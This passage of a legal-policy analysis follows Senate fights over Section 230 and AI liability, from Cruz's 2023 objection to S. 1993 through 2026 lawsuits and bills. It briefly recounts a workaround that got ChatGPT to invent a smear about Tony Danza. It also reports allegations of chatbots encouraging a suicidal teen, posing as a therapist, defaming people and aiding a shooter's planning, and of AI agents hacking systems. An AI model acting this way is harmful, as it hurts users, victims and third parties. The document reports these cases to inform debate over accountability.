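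Cruz's ratio of 14 between American and Chinese investment is less well supported. ABI Research's *AI Hardware/Software Investment by Country in 2023* page puts American investment at $50.6 billion and Chinese investment at $11.2 billion, a ratio of about 4.5, although the percentages on the same page imply a smaller gap. Stanford data for 2023, which Brookings uses, put the US at $67.2 billion and China at $7.8 billion, a ratio between eight and nine. These counts cover different kinds of spending, and one limited to startups could produce Cruz's figure. The United States was well ahead in all of them.

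The comparison also leaves out much of what China spends, because a tally of private investment largely misses government funding. Cruz himself said that China was pursuing AI "through government-directed funds", and an S&P Global report covered by Axios (2024) said that much of China's AI spending was likely to come directly from the government.

### Would lawsuits have slowed American AI?

None of these figures connects investment to Section 230. The R Street Institute tried to make that connection in the analysis it published before the floor exchange. It argued that the immunity let internet companies host speech without constant fear of lawsuits, which attracted capital and talent from around the world. By 2021 the digital economy made up 10.3% of US output and supplied 8 million jobs. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, told Cohen that Section 230 was the "secret sauce" of American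 success.

R Street used an example about the actor Tony Danza to argue that S. 1993 would cause harm. ChatGPT refused to write a harmful lie about him. When told to assume that he hates puppies and to invent a reason, it made up an allergy and labelled the whole answer fiction. A user could cut the label and publish the rest as fact, and under the bill OpenAI could not use Section 230 if Danza sued. R Street concluded that because people will always find a way round safeguards, AI companies "could not operate at all".

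The example shows an unfairness, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Danza would still have to prove defamation, and OpenAI could answer that it had presented the story as fiction and that the user had passed it off as true. The costs would also fall unevenly, because Microsoft can pay for years of litigation, while a startup might not survive one case that a judge would otherwise have dismissed early. This uneven burden is a better argument for Cruz's side than the prediction of collapse, and it fits his focus on protecting startup funding.

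R Street's evidence about foreign rivals is weaker. R Street said China had 227 of the world's 500 most powerful computers and the United States 118, but those numbers come from the November 2019 ranking. By November 2023, the United States led 161 to 104. R Street also treated the release of Falcon 180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates 2.5 times the size of Meta's Llama 2, as proof that America had lost its lead in open-source AI, but a larger model is not necessarily better.

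Erwin took the argument further, predicting that AI development would move to China or the Emirates and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would become more likely. But moving abroad generally wouldn't shield a company from American lawsuits if it still sold its chatbot to Americans.

Investment has since grown far beyond Cruz's figure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, more than four times Stanford's total for 2023. Quartz gives the report's figure for China as $12.4 billion, a US lead of about 23 to one. The report cautions that this significantly understates Chinese spending because of government guidance funds, and Stanford HAI lists a $138 billion state-backed Chinese fund among the events of 2025. Infrastructure spending has also climbed, and R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future* (2025) expected the largest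 American AI firms to spend $400 billion on it that year.

Congress never passed S. 1993, so the boom cannot show what would have happened under it, and Cruz's supporters can argue that blocking the bill helped. But companies raised this money without any assurance that Section 230 covered their chatbots, so it is hard to believe that investors required one. Investors may have assumed the immunity existed or expected profits large enough to cover any lawsuits. The evidence on competition with China is equally ambiguous. According to Quartz, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points by March 2026, so China nearly caught up in performance even though S. 1993 had failed.

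### Why social media and not AI?

After Cruz objected, Hawley recalled him saying in a Judiciary Committee hearing that, instead of looking for a thousand ways to regulate Big Tech, Congress might do best to let people go to court. Hawley asked him why that would be any different for AI.

Cruz did not dispute the quotation. He said he was still "quite open" to using liability against Big Tech, but only in a focused way. Letting trial lawyers sue every technology company over AI, he said, was not "prudent policy" when America needed to lead. He said the aim should be to change the behavior that harms children and consumers.

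This explains why Cruz would be more cautious about AI than about social media, but not which AI lawsuits he would allow. Harm to children was the one AI harm both senators plainly wanted to stop. Cruz could have offered to support a bill limited to it, but he offered only to work with Hawley on something unspecified. Hawley replied that Congress could start with the target of treating these companies like any others. That also avoids the question, because it would cover every claim involving AI instead of targeting particular ones. He thanked Cruz for the debate and remarked that senators seldom have one any more. *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed, Defends Americans’ Right to Protect Themselves*, from Hawley's office, shows him making the same equal-treatment argument the following year.

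Both speeches assume that Section 230 protects what an AI generates. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Reason (2023) inferred that they must think the law already shields AI services. Hawley had told Altman in May that the law did not protect him, but in December he told the Senate that it prevented parents from suing.

If Section 230 does not cover AI output, parents could already sue as Hawley wanted, at least when a company's chatbot wrote the harmful words. Masnick argued in the Above the Law post that the bill would then be unnecessary. It would still have spared those parents an argument over immunity at the start of each case, a modest benefit to weigh against the immunity that ordinary websites could have lost.

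Cruz's position changes more if Section 230 does not cover chatbots' answers. In that case, the companies he wanted to protect were already open to lawsuits over those answers, and investors had put in the $38 billion anyway. His objection would have preserved immunity only for services that host other people's posts and happen to use AI, and he never mentioned those services. Congress would have had to pass a new immunity to protect companies from lawsuits over their chatbots' answers.

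## Lawsuits and bills since the objection

S. 1993 made no progress after Cruz objected. The U.S. Senate (2023) record for the bill lists Blumenthal as the only cosponsor and ends on 14 June 2023, the day Hawley introduced it and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. By then, a mother in Florida had brought the kind of lawsuit that Hawley had said Section 230 prevented.

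### Families sue over chatbots

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after becoming attached to a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia alleged that the company had programmed its chatbots to pass as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). She also sued the app's founders and Google, which she called a co-creator of the technology.

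The companies asked Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, to dismiss the case. A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would give her a legal claim. The companies relied mainly on the First Amendment and did not invoke Section 230. In May 2025 Conway denied most of their motion. Futurism quotes her as writing that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She let the claims for wrongful death and deceptive trade practices proceed and dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

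Conway also held that product liability law could apply to the app. This exposed Google to liability too, as the alleged maker of a component, according to *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026). Conway limited the holding to defects in the app itself, as opposed to ideas expressed in its conversations. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app, but chatbot responses that encourage a suicidal boy are harder to classify.

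Suing over a product's design also helps a plaintiff avoid Section 230, because she is not asking the court to treat the company as the publisher of someone else's words. The law firm Quinn Emanuel thinks plaintiffs are changing how they frame their claims, and does not think courts are abandoning the immunity altogether.

Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early, and in January 2026 they agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families before Garcia's case reached a jury or an appeals court. Hawley was wrong, at least in this case, that a parent could not sue, but the settlement did not change the law.

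*Raine v. OpenAI* could test Section 230 more directly. Adam Raine's parents sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son killed himself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that they brought claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. They alleged that OpenAI cut off users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to cut off conversations about self-harm.

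In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the death, said Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and listed Section 230 among its defenses. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that he did not think his company was claiming Section 230 protection. Defendants routinely list every defense they might later want, so the filing does not show that OpenAI expects to win on this one. But Altman's testimony was a poor guide to what the company's lawyers would argue, and Hawley's worry now has more substance than it had in 2023.

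California's courts are now handling the Raine case together with other ChatGPT lawsuits. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists it among them, and Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* says the suits concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The litigation was still at an early stage in August 2026, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

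### Two defamation cases

Mark Walters, the radio host whose suit against OpenAI was pending when Cruz objected, lost it in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial, and did not rely on Section 230. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court found that no reasonable reader would have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings, and that OpenAI had not been negligent, because it had worked to reduce such errors.

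OpenAI's win under ordinary defamation law counts against the R Street Institute's prediction that AI companies could not operate without immunity. But OpenAI took almost two years to win a case over one false answer that the journalist never published, and a startup might have found such a long defense hard to afford.

Google has been less successful against Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who says its Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the suit proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Adams said the early stages depended on ordinary defamation precedents.

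Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, citing the chatbot's own statements as evidence. Adams declined to rule this out before discovery. That was generous, because a chatbot that invents crimes can also invent an account of its own programming. Critics of S. 1993 had warned about suits that reach discovery on a thin allegation, and Starbuck's did so without the bill becoming law.

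### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, she alleges that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have designed the product to alert someone to a specific plan for violence. Ikner has pleaded not guilty to murder.

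Joshi's lawyers anticipated a Section 230 defense by arguing that OpenAI created and trained the model and runs it as an active conversational product, not a passive platform, according to News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026). OpenAI moved to dismiss on other grounds, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the planned attack and was under no legal duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi has since replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. Law360's summaries of the two filings do not mention Section 230.

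The duty to warn may be the harder problem for Joshi. American law does not usually make a company responsible for a stranger's crime, and Joshi's husband had no dealings with OpenAI. S. 1993 would not have helped her with that. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second suit in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and, in June, sued the company and Altman in what his office called the first such case by a state.

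### Rulings on Section 230 and AI

No appeals court has decided whether Section 230 protects what an AI generates. In August 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* still described the use of Section 230 for products that transform or summarize content as "an issue of first impression", one that courts had not yet settled. A few trial judges have ruled on parts of the question.

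The most important of these rulings is *Bouck v. Meta*, which a federal court in northern California issued in March 2026. The plaintiffs said scammers had used Meta's AI tools to make ads. The tools can produce many versions of an ad, some with text or images the scammer never asked for. The court held that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Meta itself had created this material, so Section 230 did not bar their claims at that stage. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call that conclusion unprecedented.

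*Bouck* fits the material contribution test well, because it separates what the scammer supplied from what the software added. It also suggests that a chatbot company would struggle to claim immunity for an accusation its model made up. But the case concerned an advertising tool, and the judge had to assume the allegations were true. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that other courts do not have to follow the ruling and that the Ninth Circuit may never affirm it.

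In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), however, a judge of the same court held that X did not lose its immunity by using AI to moderate posts. The coalition that opposed S. 1993 had feared the bill would remove this protection.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), however, the Third Circuit Court of Appeals held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok when its algorithm recommended a video of a dangerous "blackout challenge" to a child. The court reasoned that if a platform's selection of videos is its own expression under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230. That creates a risk for chatbot companies, because arguing that a chatbot's answers are their protected speech makes it harder to argue that the answers came from somebody else.

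A clear answer from an appeals court could take years. The first companies to lose on Section 230 may settle, as Character Technologies did after losing its First Amendment argument. Since *California v. Meta*, a company in the Ninth Circuit's federal courts must normally wait until the case ends to appeal a ruling on Section 230. One possible test, a proposed class action over sexual images that Grok allegedly made, has stalled over where it should be heard. Musk's xAI asked a judge in San José to halt the case while the company sought to move it to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026).

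### A claim instead of a missing defense

Hawley's next major liability bill addressed a gap in S. 1993, which would have removed a defense without giving anyone a new right to sue. In September 2025 he and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal cause of action for product liability when they cause harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker.

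The difference would matter in a case like Garcia's. S. 1993 would have barred a Section 230 defense, which the companies never raised. They disputed whether an app counts as a product, and the AI LEAD Act would settle that question in the plaintiff's favor nationwide. The act would be less useful to someone like Walters, because product liability mostly covers injuries to people and property, and his complaint was about harm to his reputation.

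Basing liability on a defect also avoids much of the trouble with the word "involves". A forum with a spellchecker would face little risk of liability for a user's libel, since nobody could plausibly claim that a defect in the spellchecker caused it.

A new federal claim does not automatically override Section 230, however, so a company could still raise the immunity unless Congress ruled it out. Carson told the Senate in March 2026 that legislation from Hawley and Durbin would make clear that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI. If so, the AI LEAD Act would also achieve the main aim of S. 1993. The AI LEAD Act's endorsers include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Tech Justice Law Project, which helps represent the Raines. Cruz warned in 2023 against letting trial lawyers loose on the industry, so their support is unlikely to persuade him.

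### Repeal, and the March 2026 hearing

Durbin and Graham went much further in December 2025 with the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would repeal all of Section 230 two years after enactment. *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, 2025) lists Hawley, Blumenthal and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, among the sponsors. Blumenthal said the bill would force technology companies to negotiate reforms or lose their immunity permanently.

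Repealing Section 230 would end the argument over whether a chatbot counts as "another" content provider. It would also treat forums with and without AI tools the same, by removing immunity from both. Repeal would also remove the good-faith protection for moderation, which S. 1993 would have kept.

Cruz, by then chair of the Commerce Committee, held a hearing on Section 230 on 18 March 2026. He opposed full repeal because he thought platforms would "engage in more censorship to protect themselves from litigation", according to the Riverfront Times' *Section 230 Reform Centers AI, Censorship, Children's Safety* (2026). He had made the same argument to Hawley in 2023. His reported remarks were about censorship, while Carson pressed the case on AI. Daphne Keller of Stanford warned that removing the immunity would hurt users' speech and smaller companies without making the internet safer.

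Carson also warned the committee against blocking state AI laws before Congress had written a federal framework. He said this would stop states from applying their tort law (the law of civil injuries) to AI. Garcia, the Raines, Walters and Joshi all sued mainly under state law, so a sweeping federal ban could do more to end such cases than Section 230 has done so far. A ban on AI-specific state statutes alone would leave ordinary negligence suits in place, so the risk to these cases depends on the ban's wording. Carson suggested that a federal framework could include mandatory liability insurance, with requirements that rise with a system's capability and risk.

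### Cruz objects twice more

On 29 September 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, an AI safety bill. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Cruz had been negotiating his own safety bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. That morning *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that their talks were at a standstill and that Cruz was frustrated by this.

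Cruz gave fuller reasons the next day, when he blocked Blackburn's NO FAKES Act. Her bill would give every American a federal intellectual property right in their voice and likeness, and let people sue over AI deepfakes that violate it. Section 230 already has an exception for intellectual property, so this right could let victims sue platforms without a change to the immunity. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz argued the bill could apply to satire, such as articles in The Onion, or the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares.

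In 2023 Cruz had complained that the Commerce Committee had not considered Hawley's bill, S. 1993, and had warned about the race with China. He could not make the same procedural complaint about Blackburn's bill, the NO FAKES Act. He had voted for it in committee that summer, and Senator Chris Coons, a cosponsor, pointed out that it had been through hearings and markups. Cruz objected anyway, which suggests the procedural complaint mattered less to him in 2023 than it sounded. But his objection to the NO FAKES Act was more specific than anything he said against S. 1993, and a right to control one's likeness can be used against a parody.

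Cruz offered to work with Blackburn, as he had with Hawley. He also cited his own Take It Down Act as the only major AI bill to have become law in the current Congress. The act is a fair example of the targeted approach he had recommended in 2023. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent and requires platforms to remove them on request, but it does not give victims a right to sue.

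### Liability for AI agents

Hawley's newest bill concerns AI's actions more than its speech. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computer systems of several companies and governments. In early October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

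The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes its terms. An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

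The bill responds to a real difficulty in hacking law, which generally requires intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September that this standard was written for human perpetrators. The Ninth Circuit had ruled that summer that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under the hacking law, but Techdirt observed that the challenge is working out which person. The bill's "should have known" standard would make it easier to hold a developer responsible when nobody intended a break-in. Section 230 is unlikely to matter much here, because breaking into a computer is not publishing, and the immunity has never applied to federal crimes.

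Ohm thought existing consumer protection and state tort law could support civil suits, but urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Most of the subcommittee's other Republicans were wary of regulation and stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Cruz had made the same argument in 2023, and Hawley's disagreement with it now put him at odds with the White House as well.

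A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Joshi is one such third party.

All these bills belong to the 119th Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Any that both chambers have not passed by then will lapse, as S. 1993 did. By 7 October 2026 the latest reported steps were these:

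| Bill | Approach | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Creates a product liability claim | Introduced, September 2025 |
| Sunset Section 230 Act | Repeals Section 230 after two years | Introduced, December 2025 |
| Warner's AI safety bill | Addresses AI risk and security | Blocked by Cruz, 29 September 2026 |
| NO FAKES Act | Creates a right in one's voice and likeness | Blocked by Cruz, 30 September 2026, after committee approval |
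| AI Agent Accountability Act | Extends hacking law to agents' makers and operators | Introduced, October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Eases suits by third parties | Announced, October 2026 |
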